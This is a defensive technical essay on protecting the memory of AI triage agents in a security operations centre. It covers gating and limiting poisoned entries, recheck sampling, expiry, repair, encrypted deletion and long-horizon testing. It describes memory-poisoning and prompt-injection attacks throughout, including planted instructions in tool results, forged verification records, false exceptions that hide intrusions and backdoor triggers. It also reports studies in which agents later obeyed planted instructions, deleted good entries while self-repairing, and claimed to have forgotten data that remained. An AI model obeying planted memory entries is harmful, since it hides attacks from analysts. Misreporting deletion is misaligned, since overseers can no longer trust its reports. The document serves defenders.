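### Limiting what an entry can cause

Another approach is to assume that the agent may accept a false entry as true, and to stop it from acting on that entry alone. Lin and colleagues describe three decisions between retrieval and action. The first is whether the entry is valid for this request. An old backup schedule may help someone investigate last year's incident, but it shouldn't guide the response to tonight's. The second is whether the entries conflict. Two exceptions, for example, can each look reasonable but give different owners for the same job. A system called MemGov checks for such conflicts and returns either a compatible set or a record of the conflicting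 entries. The third decision is whether the action is permitted and its preconditions have been met.

Information-flow control deals with part of the third decision. It uses origin labels, like those in Louck's TMA-NM, to restrict where data can go and what it can influence. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that Lin and colleagues cite, separate the data an agent reads from the control of its actions, and limit how untrusted content can affect tool use or the order of steps. Under such a rule, a log line could supply a server name for a search but couldn't cause the agent to start isolating servers.

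If untrusted data could never influence a closure, a triage agent could never close anything, because its verdict has to depend on logs that attackers partly write. A SOC therefore has to let such data influence closures through a few narrow routes. One is a comparison of script hashes, which returns only "match" or "no match" to the agent.

*PerMIT* (2026) controls the values that an agent passes to its tools. A value can go to a sensitive tool without confirmation only if it matches, byte for byte, a stored trusted value or one that the user has already confirmed for that tool. If an analyst has confirmed "FILE-07" for log searches, the agent still needs another confirmation to pass it to the isolation tool. If a poisoned entry has changed the name to "FILE-01", the comparison fails unless somebody has confirmed that name as well.

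According to Lin and colleagues, PerMIT's machine-checked proof covers the integrity of actions in the single-user version. An extension that relies on endorsements from a wider community needs further assumptions about probability, so a SOC with many analysts can't assume the guarantee applies to it.

Exact matching also doesn't show whether the action is wise. A false entry can lead the agent to isolate the correctly named but healthy FILE-07. Under one option in the design, a user's confirmation covers all their later uses of the same value with the same tool. This is convenient for searches but risky for isolation, because an approval from a real incident in January could let the agent disconnect the server in June. For isolation, each approval should expire when the incident ends.

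Proof-of-Execution Memory, by Rahman and Kim, addresses another kind of false entry, a record of a check that never happened. Lin and colleagues explain that the system checks a receipt written by the trusted software that runs the tools before it lets the agent skip a completed check, so a memory entry stating "script verified" is not enough. This addresses the forged records described by Karamchandani and colleagues more directly than checking whether similar entries agree, and it works equally well with one entry or a hundred.

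The receipts in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) showed that the recorded steps had taken place, provided that the software running them was trustworthy, but not that the answers were right. Every receipt passed its integrity checks, yet a rough score for the answers was only 7.8%, the same as without receipts. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems through which agents trade services, notes that a proof of execution shows that a task meets the agreed condition only if the proof includes that condition. For FILE-07, a receipt therefore has to show that the script's hash matched the approved hash. A receipt showing only that some program computed a hash wouldn't distinguish the approved script from an intruder's.

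Receipts can also become outdated. A receipt for Tuesday's login check doesn't show who logged in on Wednesday. But if the SOC has analysed a file, the result applies to any file with the same hash, so the agent can reasonably skip a second analysis.

### A proposed rule for closing and isolating

A SOC could combine these ideas by letting memory alone prompt a search or raise an alert's priority, but requiring fresh evidence to close an alert or isolate a machine. An unnecessary search usually takes seconds, while a wrong closure can hide an intruder and a wrong isolation can stop a department's work. None of the studies above tested this proposal.

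Fresh evidence needs a strict definition, or the agent may cite the remembered case as evidence. The evidence should come from a query that the software ran after the alert fired, about the activity that triggered the alert. An agent's new summary of an old ticket doesn't qualify. At least one source should be outside the control of the account and machine under investigation.

| Step | Is memory alone enough? | What else the software requires |
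|---|---|---|
| Search more logs | Yes | Nothing, within the usual permissions and search limits |
| Raise the alert's priority | Yes | Nothing |
| Lower the alert's priority | No | The same evidence as for closure |
| Close the alert | No | A current record that explains the activity and shows that someone authorised it |
| Isolate the machine | No | A current sign of compromise on that machine or in its traffic |

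Lowering the priority belongs with closure, because an alert at the bottom of a long queue may never reach an analyst.

For the alert on FILE-07, the software would fetch the hash of tonight's script from the log, the approved hash from the current job definition, and the schedule from the job scheduler. The agent uses the exception to determine which systems to check and whom to ask if something doesn't match. The exception still saves most of the work, because the agent doesn't have to discover that svc-backup runs a backup or find the team responsible for it.

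The following invented cases test the rule on paper.

| What is happening | What the memory suggests | What the fresh check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary backup runs. | Close | The hash matches and the job is due. | The agent closes the alert correctly. |
| An intruder runs another script as svc-backup at 02:10. | Close | The hash differs. | The agent escalates. |
| An intruder copies files at 04:15, after a week of harmless disk checks. | Close | No job is due at 04:15. | The agent escalates. |
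| The backup has moved to another account, and an intruder uses the old one. | Close | The scheduler has no job for svc-backup. | The agent escalates. |
| A false entry claims that FILE-07 is infected. | Isolate | Nothing current supports the claim. | The agent raises the priority, and the server stays online. |
| An intruder has changed both the script and its job definition. | Close | Everything matches. | The agent closes a real attack. |

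The rule protects the decision from a bad memory, but the last case shows that fresh evidence can also be unreliable if an intruder controls its source, such as the scheduler or job definition.

If two agents read the same memory entry, the second agent's opinion is not a substitute for fresh evidence. Mitra and colleagues recommend that at least one independent party verify each action before it takes place. Their verifier can consult logs of past behaviour, and poisoned history could mislead it just as it could mislead the agent. For closures and isolations, the verifier should therefore work from current data and have no access to the memory that prompted the action.

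A serious objection to the rule is that false escalations also do harm. They use up analysts' time and lead them to expect that the next alert will be harmless too. Mitra and colleagues list alert fatigue among the factors that lengthen the delay in finding breaches. An intruder could exploit the rule by planting entries that raise the priority of harmless alerts until the real one is far down the queue. Raising one alert's priority always lowers another's relative position, so this part of the rule isn't as harmless as a log search.

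Two limits would help. Memory could raise an alert's priority by at most one level, and alerts raised by memory alone could fill at most, say, a tenth of the urgent queue. An attacker could still fill that tenth, but the rest of the queue would follow the ordinary order. The SOC should also record how often each memory entry raises an alert that turns out to be harmless, and review the entries that do so most often.

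The extra work from the rule depends mostly on how often the fresh check fails on harmless activity. Suppose 200 alerts a day match an exception, and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each one the agent escalates. If the fresh check fails on 2% of them, analysts get four extra alerts, or one hour of work. If it fails on 30%, perhaps because teams change their scripts without updating the job definitions, they get 60 alerts, or 15 hours of work. At that rate, the SOC should fix the definitions before it turns on the rule, because analysts would soon start closing the failures without investigating them.

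Waiting for evidence before isolating a machine is also risky. Mitra and colleagues cite a report that attackers now cross networks in under 30 minutes, so the check before isolation has to be a query that takes seconds. If the relevant logs are unavailable, the agent should call a person at once rather than wait for the logs. An organisation might also allow a milder, reversible step on weaker evidence, such as blocking one outgoing connection, if the system's owner has agreed to it beforehand.

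### Rechecking a random sample

Even with the rule, the agent will wrongly close some alerts because both the exception and the fresh evidence are wrong. A person could find these mistakes by rechecking every match, but 200 alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, which would cancel most of the benefit of exceptions. Rechecking a random 5%, or ten alerts, would take 2.5 hours a day.

If each use of an abused exception has a 5% chance of a recheck, the probability of catching the abuse at least once in n uses is:

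1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Uses of the abused exception | Probability that a recheck catches it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 45 | 90% |

An intruder who triggers the exception once a night reaches ten uses in ten nights and 45 in about six weeks. Sampling therefore helps against long abuse but does almost nothing against someone who needs only one night to copy the files.

The table also assumes that the analyst recognises every abuse. If she recognises 70%, the chance of catching each use falls from 5% to 3.5%. The chance of at least one catch in ten uses is then about 30%, and it takes 65 uses to reach 90%. Analysts will probably do better if they investigate the alert before they see the exception, because they are more likely to accept a plausible explanation when it appears at the top of the ticket.

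The SOC can get more from the same 2.5 hours by sampling unevenly. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily matches involve important file servers. Analysts could recheck five of those and five of the other 180. They would then have a 94% chance of discovering abuse on a file server within ten uses, but about a 25% chance elsewhere, down from 40%. This is reasonable if the file servers hold the data an intruder is most likely to want. The other machines still need some rechecks, or an intruder who learns the policy can work there instead.

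Software outside the agent should choose the sample of alerts for human review after the agent has reached its verdict. If the agent knows in advance which alerts a person will see, or if the selection follows a pattern such as every twentieth alert, the checked cases may not represent the rest. In addition to the random sample, the first few uses of each new exception should be rechecked, because a mistake in its scope is likely to show up early.

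## Expiry, deletion and repair after poisoning

When a recheck exposes a false exception, deleting it is only the first step of the repair, because agents may have used it to write other entries and close alerts. The SOC can find those entries and alerts only if its software was already recording how agents used the memory.

### What to log before anything goes wrong

| Record | What it contains | What the team can find out from it |
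|---|---|---|
| Write | Entry ID and version, time, author and approver | When agents could first use the false entry, and who approved it |
| Source | The channel, a link to the evidence, and the ID of every entry in the context window at the time | What else came from the same source, and which entries derive from the false one |
| Read | Entry ID and version, agent, case and time | Which cases the false entry reached |
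| Action | The verdict or tool call, and the case it belongs to | Which closures, isolations and messages may be wrong |

Reads are the easiest events to leave out of the log, because a search changes nothing in the store. Without a record of reads, the team may know that an exception was false for 40 days but not which of several thousand alerts it affected. If agents handle 200 alerts a day and retrieve five entries for each, logging the reads adds only 1,000 short lines a day.

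The log should record the IDs of entries but not their text, or it becomes a second copy of the memory. Agents must also not be able to edit the log.

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot records each memory update in the organisation's audit log, and SOC analysts can search these records in Microsoft Defender and Sentinel. An analyst who finds a hostile document can therefore check whether Copilot changed its memory soon after reading it.

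Microsoft also aims to let analysts trace a memory from the original document to its influence on later conversations. The logged event it names covers only the writing of a memory, so an analyst could use it to date a suspicious memory but not to list the answers that memory changed. Microsoft is also describing an office assistant, so a SOC with its own triage agents has to build equivalent logs for them.

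### How long each kind of entry should last

Expiry limits the damage from bad entries that nobody has discovered. If bad entries arrive at a steady rate and none are removed early, the number in use settles at:

bad entries admitted per month × months before expiry

In the invented write-gate example, two hostile entries a month got through. After a year, 24 are in use without expiry, compared with about 6 under a 90-day limit. At the less favourable rate of six a month, the figures are 72 and 18.

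A 90-day limit does nothing against an intruder who needs the exception for one night, but it helps more against long intrusions. Mitra and colleagues cite an average intrusion length of 181 days. An exception planted on the first day of an intrusion that long would expire about halfway through.

These figures assume that someone rechecks the evidence before renewing an entry. A SOC with 200 exceptions and a 90-day limit would have about 67 renewals a month, or nearly 17 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Renewing every entry that agents still use would protect the worst ones. For example, a false svc-backup exception that closes an alert every night would never expire. Lin and colleagues warn that retention based on how often or how recently agents used an entry can keep hostile entries and discard legitimate ones.

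Different kinds of entry also go out of date at different speeds. The limits below are suggested starting points, and no study has tested them.

| Entry | Suggested limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | 90 days after the owner last confirmed the activity | A false or outdated one hides attacks. |
| Contact | 90 days, or as soon as the company directory changes | People change jobs, and a false contact undermines every later phone check. |
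| Malicious IP address or domain | 30 to 90 days as a reason to block, then only as a lead | Someone else may take it over. |
| Malicious file hash | None, but analysts can correct the verdict | A changed file gets a new hash. |
| Procedure | One year, or when a tool it uses changes | Its steps may stop working or skip a new check. |
| Summary | The earliest expiry date among its sources | It may repeat a fact that is no longer true. |
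| Record of a confirmed attack | As long as the organisation's retention rules allow | The same method may return. |

### When an attack returns after two years

Expiry can also remove knowledge that the SOC will need again. Suppose an intruder hides commands in the settings file of the backup software, and three analysts spend four days working out the method. Two years later, another intruder uses it. If the SOC deleted the record after 90 days, the original analysts may have left by then, and the new team may have to repeat the analysis while the intruder is active.

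The SOC can avoid most of this loss by moving expired entries to an archive that only investigators can search. Investigators can still use an expired entry to decide where to look, but it no longer counts as evidence for closing an alert or blocking an address. Entries that make the agent more suspicious of an activity can stay in use longer than exceptions, because they usually do less harm if they are false.

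An archive also carries risks. A thief who copies it learns about years of weaknesses, and old details can mislead an investigator. For example, the IP address that the first intruder used may now belong to a hospital. The method is usually the most useful part of a rare attack's record, so the archive can describe that and leave out employees' names and details of unaffected machines.

### Why an agent should not repair its own memory

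The quickest repair would be to ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent came across a false or harmful rule during an ordinary task. On average, the rule ended up in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% of all cases it went on to cause the harm the researchers had specified.

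The researchers then gave each agent whose memory held the rule the same neutral request, which did not identify the rule. The agents removed or neutralised the rule in 86.3% of these cases, but preserved all the entries they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In a SOC, an agent that removes a false exception might also delete the record of a real intrusion.

The results depended heavily on which parts were combined. With the memory system A-MEM and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repair succeeded in 87.6% of cases under OpenClaw but 21.2% under Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and a language model judged most outcomes, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Small differences between products therefore mean little, but the loss of good entries is too common to ignore.

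### Repairing the svc-backup exception

People and ordinary software can do the repair more safely. In the case that the write gate could miss, an intruder uses a storage engineer's account to change both the backup script and its job definition. The false exception enters the memory on 3 March. On 12 April, an analyst doing a random recheck reads the script and sees that it also sends the company's files to an outside address. While incident responders deal with the account and the server, the team responsible for the memory takes six steps.

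1. Freeze writes. The software stops admitting entries and ends the agents' open sessions, since an agent that has already read the exception could write it back. New proposals wait in quarantine. The team saves a copy of the memory and its logs as evidence. Triage continues, but agents escalate any alert whose exception relies on the storage team's job definitions.

2. Find the bad entry. The recheck has already identified it. If the investigation had started with the stolen files, the team would have listed the alerts that agents wrongly closed and looked for entries that appeared in all of them. It also checks what else came from the same source, and finds that the stolen account changed a job behind another exception, for the server FILE-09.

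3. Trace the descendants. The logs list every entry that agents wrote with either exception in their context window. There are two: a monthly summary, and a general note that service accounts run PowerShell backups at night.

4. Quarantine all four entries. Agents can no longer retrieve them, but investigators can. The team resubmits some old alerts to confirm that none of the four comes back.

5. Restore or recompute. An analyst takes the backup script from before 3 March, computes its hash and proposes a new exception through the gate. The software writes a new summary from the unaffected cases. Nothing reliable supports the general note, so it stays in quarantine.

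6. Reopen the cases. The logs show that agents used the exceptions to close 40 alerts on FILE-07 and 18 on FILE-09. They also read the general note while handling 26 alerts on other servers.

The 40 alerts on FILE-07 can go into one incident file because the same script caused them all. So can the 18 on FILE-09. The other 26 need separate reviews, which take 6.5 hours at 15 minutes each. If the SOC required fresh evidence for closure, most of these verdicts will probably stand. The analyst still has to check that nobody used the stolen account to alter the job definitions cited as evidence.

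The team also has to correct information that has left the memory, because changing the memory won't correct what was already shared. If an agent told a partner organisation that the script's hash was safe, someone has to contact the partner.

Resubmitting old alerts in step 4 matters because a label may not stop an agent from using an entry. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems in which a policy had been marked as revoked. None kept revoked policies out of the results in every case, and agents took unsafe actions because of them, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Changing a single search setting took one system from unsafe to safe. Querying the same store a second time gave no protection because it was not an independent check.

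### Restoring an old copy

In step 5, the team could restore the whole memory to an earlier date instead of repairing individual entries. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a complete copy of the memory after every write. When a user asks in ordinary language to go back to an earlier state, the system searches descriptions of the changes, picks a version and restores it. The agent then reads only from that version.

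Restoration worked much better than telling a model to ignore what it had learned later. On questions about long conversations, answers after a restoration scored 31 to 39 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, depending on the model. Answers scored below 3 when the model was only told to ignore later information.

Choosing the right version was harder. On the same conversations, ChronoMem's first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests, and the correct version was among its first five choices for 38.9%. A SOC should therefore select a version by its date or ID, which it can get from the write log.

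Restoring an old copy also removes good work. If the SOC returns to the memory of 2 March, it loses everything that agents and analysts added over the next 40 days, which could be about 1,300 entries at 1,000 proposals a month. ChronoMem deletes the later versions after a restoration, so the team needs its own copy of them to recover the good entries. Su and colleagues do not try to reverse effects outside the memory, such as an isolated server or a closed ticket.

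A full restoration makes most sense when the logs are incomplete, or when an attacker has changed so many entries that the team cannot separate them from the good ones. The restored copy must come from before the first bad write, which may be much earlier than the first visible damage.

### Repairing only what depended on the error

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method called dependency-guided rollback. The software builds a graph that connects memory entries to the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and answers. It starts from a known bad entry and follows the connections forward to everything that may depend on that entry. It keeps items that are also supported by an unaffected source, and deactivates or recomputes the others.

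Dependency-guided rollback produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer support. The next best method, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so in 77.3%. Rollback also kept every good entry and used 41.8% fewer model calls.

But when agents used the repaired memory again, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method. A SOC should give this result more weight than the first, because the alert on FILE-07 will return the next night. In a separate test based on 50 longer records of agents' work, the method answered correctly in 68.0% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and 5.9% of failures returned.

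The details of the method suggest three changes for a SOC.

- **Support.** One unaffected source is enough to save an item, even if it supports only part of it. A plan that names both a server and a backup time could survive because of a source that confirms only the server. For an exception, each field needs its own support.
- **Quarantine.** Some unsupported entries stay active. The software quarantines one only if it repeats a specific detail from the bad entry, such as a number, identifier or date. The general note about service accounts might contain no such detail and survive. A SOC should quarantine every unsupported descendant.
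- **Earlier answers.** The method regenerates only the last answer in a session and leaves earlier ones unchanged. A SOC also has to reopen the alerts that its agents closed weeks before.

The method needs detailed records from the software that runs the agent, and someone has to identify the bad entry first. If a connection is missing from the records, the repair can leave part of the damage in place.

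*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing only the original errors can leave most of the damage in place. In the study, an agent solved computer tasks over five rounds and wrote new skills after each round, with its existing skills in the context window. Performance peaked in the third round, and by the fifth it was 2 percentage points above the first. Removing the harmful source skills recovered 17% of the lost performance, partly because the skills derived from them remained.

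The harmful skills were the agent's own mistakes, so the 17% does not measure recovery from a deliberate attack. The experiment also used only 50 tasks for learning and 25 for the final test. Shang and colleagues point out that existing skill libraries do not record which skills were in the context window when an agent wrote a new one, so their operators cannot later find every skill derived from a harmful one.

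They recommend testing skills before agents can use them. In their design, each new skill must pass a format check, a trial on tasks reserved for testing, and a review by a language model. The software then tests the accepted skills together, because two harmless skills can give conflicting advice. With these checks, performance rose in every round and ended 10 points above the best round without them.

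### Why deleted information survives

Repairing a poisoned memory mainly requires stopping agents from using the poisoned entry. Deleting a secret or personal data is harder, because nobody should be able to recover it afterwards and copies can remain in several places.

| Place | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Summaries and derived entries | The same fact in different words |
| Search index | The entry's embedding, from which an attacker may recover much of the text |
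| Database files | Deleted text in space that the database has not yet reused |
| Caches and open sessions | Text that an agent has already loaded |
| Change history | The old version of an edited or deleted entry |
| Backups | Everything that was in the memory on that date |

Some of these copies are easy to overlook. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) examines the code of mem0 2.2.1, a widely used memory product, and finds that its delete function writes the deleted text into a history table.

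*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested how memory systems respond when a user asks them in conversation to forget something, and found that several could not delete stored information. A-MEM could rewrite a note but not delete it. A SOC should therefore require a separate delete function and check the store after using it, since an agent's claim to have forgotten something is not evidence that the entry is gone.

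Even after every copy of an entry is deleted, other entries may reveal the same information. Suppose the SOC deletes an entry stating that an employee is under investigation. Other entries may still show that analysts searched the employee's mailbox, suspended the account and met with the personnel department. Anyone who reads those entries together can guess that the employee was under investigation.

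*MemCut* (2026) measures this problem with 456 invented secrets, each of which leaves a trail of evidence through a conversation. Deleting the message that disclosed the secret made an agent much less likely to recover it through normal search. Deletion helped far less when a model received the surviving evidence directly, as could happen if someone stole the whole store. The researchers then had a language model look through twenty search results and choose ten more messages to delete. The secret was still recoverable in 39–76% of cases, mainly because the search had not found all the revealing messages.

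*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) examines secrets that an agent can rebuild from parts. Deleting the original record often failed to prevent this when all the parts remained and the rule for combining them was public. When one part was missing, none of the three models rebuilt the whole secret, but the other parts were still exposed. The tests used artificial strings and fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about secrets described in ordinary prose.

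These results matter most for information that the SOC cannot change. It can replace a leaked password, but not an employee's history.

### Making all the descendants unreadable

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, deletes information without having to find every copy. It encrypts each entry and calculates a derived entry's key from the keys of all its sources, together with a secret value of its own:

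key of summary = function(key of source 1, …, key of source n, summary's own value)

To delete source 1, the software permanently removes its ability to calculate that source's key. It can no longer calculate the key of the summary, or of anything an agent later wrote from it. Encrypted copies in old backups become unreadable too. The method is reliable only if the software counts everything in the model's context window as a source.

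Ameur and colleagues tested LinEra on ten long conversations about everyday life. They planted 71 secrets, deleted the messages that contained them, and gave a simulated attacker every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets that leaked, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each entry | 67 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar items as sources | 13 (topic only) |
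| LinEra, counting everything in the context window | 0 |

Separate keys failed because the model had copied the secrets into other entries, which had keys of their own.

The disadvantage is that LinEra also erases harmless entries that a model wrote while a deleted message was in view. If a random share p of the messages is deleted, an entry based on f messages survives with a probability of about:

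(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived entries when the model summarised whole sessions and could also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from groups of four messages.

With session summaries, the large loss also lowered the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored it to 27.9. With four-message groups, Lin and colleagues report that the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7 before any rewriting.

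A SOC that uses such a system should therefore have agents write short notes during an investigation, each based on a few pieces of evidence. The final case summary will still depend on many sources, so the SOC should expect to rewrite it after a deletion. Without encryption that follows the sources, shorter notes could increase leakage. In the tests, the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word when it wrote from small groups of messages, compared with 60 when it summarised sessions.

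LinEra cannot erase text that was already exported, knowledge in the model's weights, or the same fact from another source. It also leaves the connections between entries visible, so a thief could learn that a deleted entry existed and how many other entries were derived from it. An attacker who obtained the keys before the deletion can still read old copies. The SOC must therefore keep old keys out of its ordinary backups, or anyone who restores a backup can undo the deletion.

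### When the law requires both deletion and preservation

A SOC may have to both erase and preserve the same information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include legal claims. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or an official investigation. Suppose the finance inquiry clears an employee, who asks the company to erase its records about them, while a colleague is suing over the same inquiry. The company's lawyers, not an agent or an analyst, should decide which records it must keep.

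A hold requires the company to preserve a record, but it doesn't usually require agents to keep using it. The SOC can move the record from live memory to a separate evidence store that only the people handling the case can access, and remove its descendants from live memory so that agents stop repeating the employee's name.

The same arrangement works for poisoned entries. The false svc-backup exception shows when the intruder acted, which account they used and who approved the entry. If the team deletes the entry in the first hour, they may lose their best evidence of how the attack worked, so they begin the repair by copying the memory and its logs.

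Retention rules are easier to apply if they treat the memory like other company records. Microsoft states that Copilot memories follow the same retention rules and investigation procedures as email, chat and documents, and that administrators can search for and remove them with the same tools. A legal team can therefore apply a hold in one place, but this does not resolve a conflict between the hold and an erasure request.

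Nobody can reverse a deletion under encryption like LinEra's, so the order of work matters more. Deleting one message could make a summary under a legal hold unreadable, including every backup. The software should check the source and all its descendants for holds before it destroys a key. If lawyers need one of them, someone has to copy it to the evidence store first and delete that copy separately later.

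Restoring a backup can bring back information that the company has already erased. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to follow the current rules on erasure and access, not the rules from the time of the backup. The SOC can keep a list of the IDs of erased entries and their descendants, and remove those entries from the restored copy before any agent can read it. The list should contain no text from the entries.

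Each hold also needs an owner and a review date. When the hold ends, the owner deletes the copy in the evidence store and completes the erasure request.

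## Testing whether the memory is fit for use

The head of the SOC usually decides whether the memory can go live. They can't judge from a list of controls whether those controls work together. An export function may leak every entry even if the write gate is sound, and restoring a backup may bring back a false exception that had been carefully removed. The head of the SOC therefore needs requirements that a tester can check, and tests that run long enough for a planted entry to take effect.

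### Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin and colleagues propose five such requirements, which they call Verifiable Memory Governance (VMG). Each is a formula that either holds or fails for a given memory at a given time. Before testing, the SOC has to declare what belongs to the memory, including its logs, summaries, search indexes and backups. Otherwise a product could pass only because its backups weren't checked.

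In the formulas below, M is the memory and m is any entry in it.

**Write authorisation** requires every entry to have an authenticated source that had permission to write it at the time:

source(m) ≠ unknown, and authorised(source(m), m, time of writing) = 1

The 1 in the formula means that software checked the permission and granted it. A statement of approval in the entry itself doesn't count. A tester compares the log of writes with the SOC's policy, then tries published poisoning attacks and counts both the hostile entries that get in and the legitimate ones that the gate blocks. The formula doesn't require entries to be true, so it still holds if two analysts follow the policy and approve a false backup schedule.

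**Provenance visibility** requires that an auditor can look up the history of every entry, and that the history is complete:

queryable(m) = 1, and lineage complete(m) = 1

A memory entry's history is complete if it identifies the original writes and every earlier entry that the present one depends on. A tester can check this by planting a few entries, letting the agent summarise and merge them, and comparing the recorded history with what happened. The tester should also look up the history from an account with fewer rights, because it may reveal restricted cases.

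**Principal-scoped retrieval** limits what a search may return. Here q is any query and p is the person or agent making it:

results(q, p, M) ⊆ {m in M : p ∈ readers(m)}

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right, so every result must be an entry that p may read now. The formula covers only searches that return entries, so summaries need a separate check.

Lin and colleagues suggest testing how the agent handles changes in access with three versions of the same history, in which a person keeps access, loses it, or loses it and then regains it. If an analyst leaves an inquiry into an employee and later rejoins it, she should see its entries again, but the agent may keep refusing because the earlier refusal is still in its memory.

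**Rollback** requires the SOC to be able to restore the memory to any recovery point t that it has declared:

live memory after restoring t = current rules applied to the live memory at t

The restored memory must match the old one, except for entries that the SOC has since erased and permissions that it has since withdrawn.

**Verified forgetting** puts a limit on what remains after a deletion:

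probability that a probe exposes the deleted item ≤ ε

Before the test, the SOC chooses ε, the highest exposure rate it will accept. The result depends on the probes, so a claim to have met the limit must state what the testers asked, how many times, and what access they had. The testers should ask for the item directly, with different wording, through related facts, and over several turns. They also have to show that the probes could recover the item before the deletion, because otherwise a failure to recover it afterward is not evidence that the deletion worked. A vendor's delete button is weak evidence that the information is gone. In the commercial agents that *FORGETMENOT* audited, complete deletion greatly reduced leakage but did not always remove all the recoverable information.

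These are specifications, and nobody has shown that a deployed system meets all five. In their survey, Lin and colleagues compared published descriptions of two memory products. The description of Mem0 does not specify write authorisation or rollback. MemOS, which shares authors with the survey, describes version records, access scopes and snapshots, but someone still has to test whether its histories are complete and its deletions reach derived entries.

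### A memory that stores nothing

An empty memory would satisfy the formulas for writing, provenance, retrieval and rollback, and it would have nothing to expose after a deletion. Lin and colleagues therefore add a usefulness condition:

score with memory ≥ minimum score > score without memory

The SOC sets the minimum before the test, then measures both scores the same way as in the earlier comparison with the memory switched off. Suppose the agent handles 52 of 100 test tasks correctly without memory, and the SOC sets the minimum at 70. With an empty memory, the agent would still score about 52, so the memory would fail the test.

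The test tasks have to depend on the memory, which rules out questions the agent can answer from the job scheduler. A better task is an alert in which the script's hash has changed and the agent has to work out whom to ask and what analysts checked last time.

Testing recall alone isn't enough either. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) presents BRIDGE, a deliberately minimal memory that matched published systems on three standard benchmarks. Clear differences appeared only when agents had to act on what they remembered. BRIDGE often retrieved the right rule, but the agent failed to apply it. Presenting the rules more clearly closed most of the gap. A SOC should therefore score the agent's verdicts and actions, not whether it can recite the exception.

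A memory can pass the usefulness condition and still lose a lot of legitimate work, because one score may not show where the losses fall. HEAMS (Goel and colleagues, 2026) tests a single memory configuration for usefulness, disclosure, user control and security. Lin and colleagues report that one policy on what the agent should recall reduced leakage, but the agent also shared less of the information it was allowed to. Reporting only the leakage rate would have made the policy look like a clear improvement.

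Learning from attacks can have the same effect. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes its own rules after harmful events. Without touching the store, the attacker carries out a genuine attack that leads the defence to write a harmful rule. The rule keeps blocking that attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. In a SOC, such a rule might make agents escalate every PowerShell alert from a file server. Lin and colleagues ask testers to report separately how many legitimate writes the memory accepts and how many authorised reads succeed.

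### Following a planted entry over time

A planted entry does its harm in a later session, so a test that ends once the agent has read the hostile text will miss most of the harm. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a test misses. They built 155 sequences of ordinary office tasks, added one hostile instruction to one tool result early in each, and let the agent continue without further interference. They ran the sequences on five memory systems and recorded separately whether the instruction entered the memory, whether it came back in later sessions, and whether the agent followed it.

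The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one type of work. Another model had improved the wording of the instructions for each memory system.

| Memory system | Followed at once (share of runs) | Saved (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later sessions) | Followed later (share of later sessions) | Followed later at least once (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
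| A-MEM | 19% | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

With Graphiti, an immediate check would have found a problem in 4% of runs, but the agent later followed the instruction in 30%. Checking only the store would overstate the risk, because Graphiti saved the instruction every time but had the lowest rate of later harm. In one run the researchers inspected, from a test with the original wording, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it returned.

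The separate rates also show where a defence could help. With Letta, better wording raised retrieval only from 65% to 72% of later sessions, but the share of those retrievals that changed the agent's behaviour rose from 24% to 64%. Limiting what an entry can cause would therefore help more than a stricter search, which would do little to reduce that share.

Tests also need ordinary cases before and after the planted instruction. In longer sequences that mixed several types of work, the rate of later harm fell over time for four of the systems, but stayed near 15% for Letta even after more than 30 tasks. When Yang and colleagues then filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, the agents retrieved the instruction less often on every system. The agent with Memora still followed it at least once in 45% of runs, while the agent with Letta never did. A test on an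 empty memory could therefore rank the products in the wrong order.

Fifty conversations may also be too few. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das and Wagner, 2026) found that memories planted in an email assistant still took effect after 100 harmless sessions. A SOC that handles 200 alerts a day gets through 100 cases in half a day, so its test should cover at least several days of work.

Yang and colleagues planted commands in office tasks and did not test defences, so their rates, like those from MPBench, don't predict how a gated SOC memory would perform.

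Testers should check several times after planting an attack and judge the system by its worst result, because a single check a week later could come at a stage when the attack looks less suspicious. Besides slow drift, the University of Calgary study covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting and backdoor triggers. In an account that Stuff republished from The Conversation, one of the researchers explains that backdoor triggers could also escape tests of individual steps. Some attacks also looked more suspicious at one stage than at a later one, before they fully developed.

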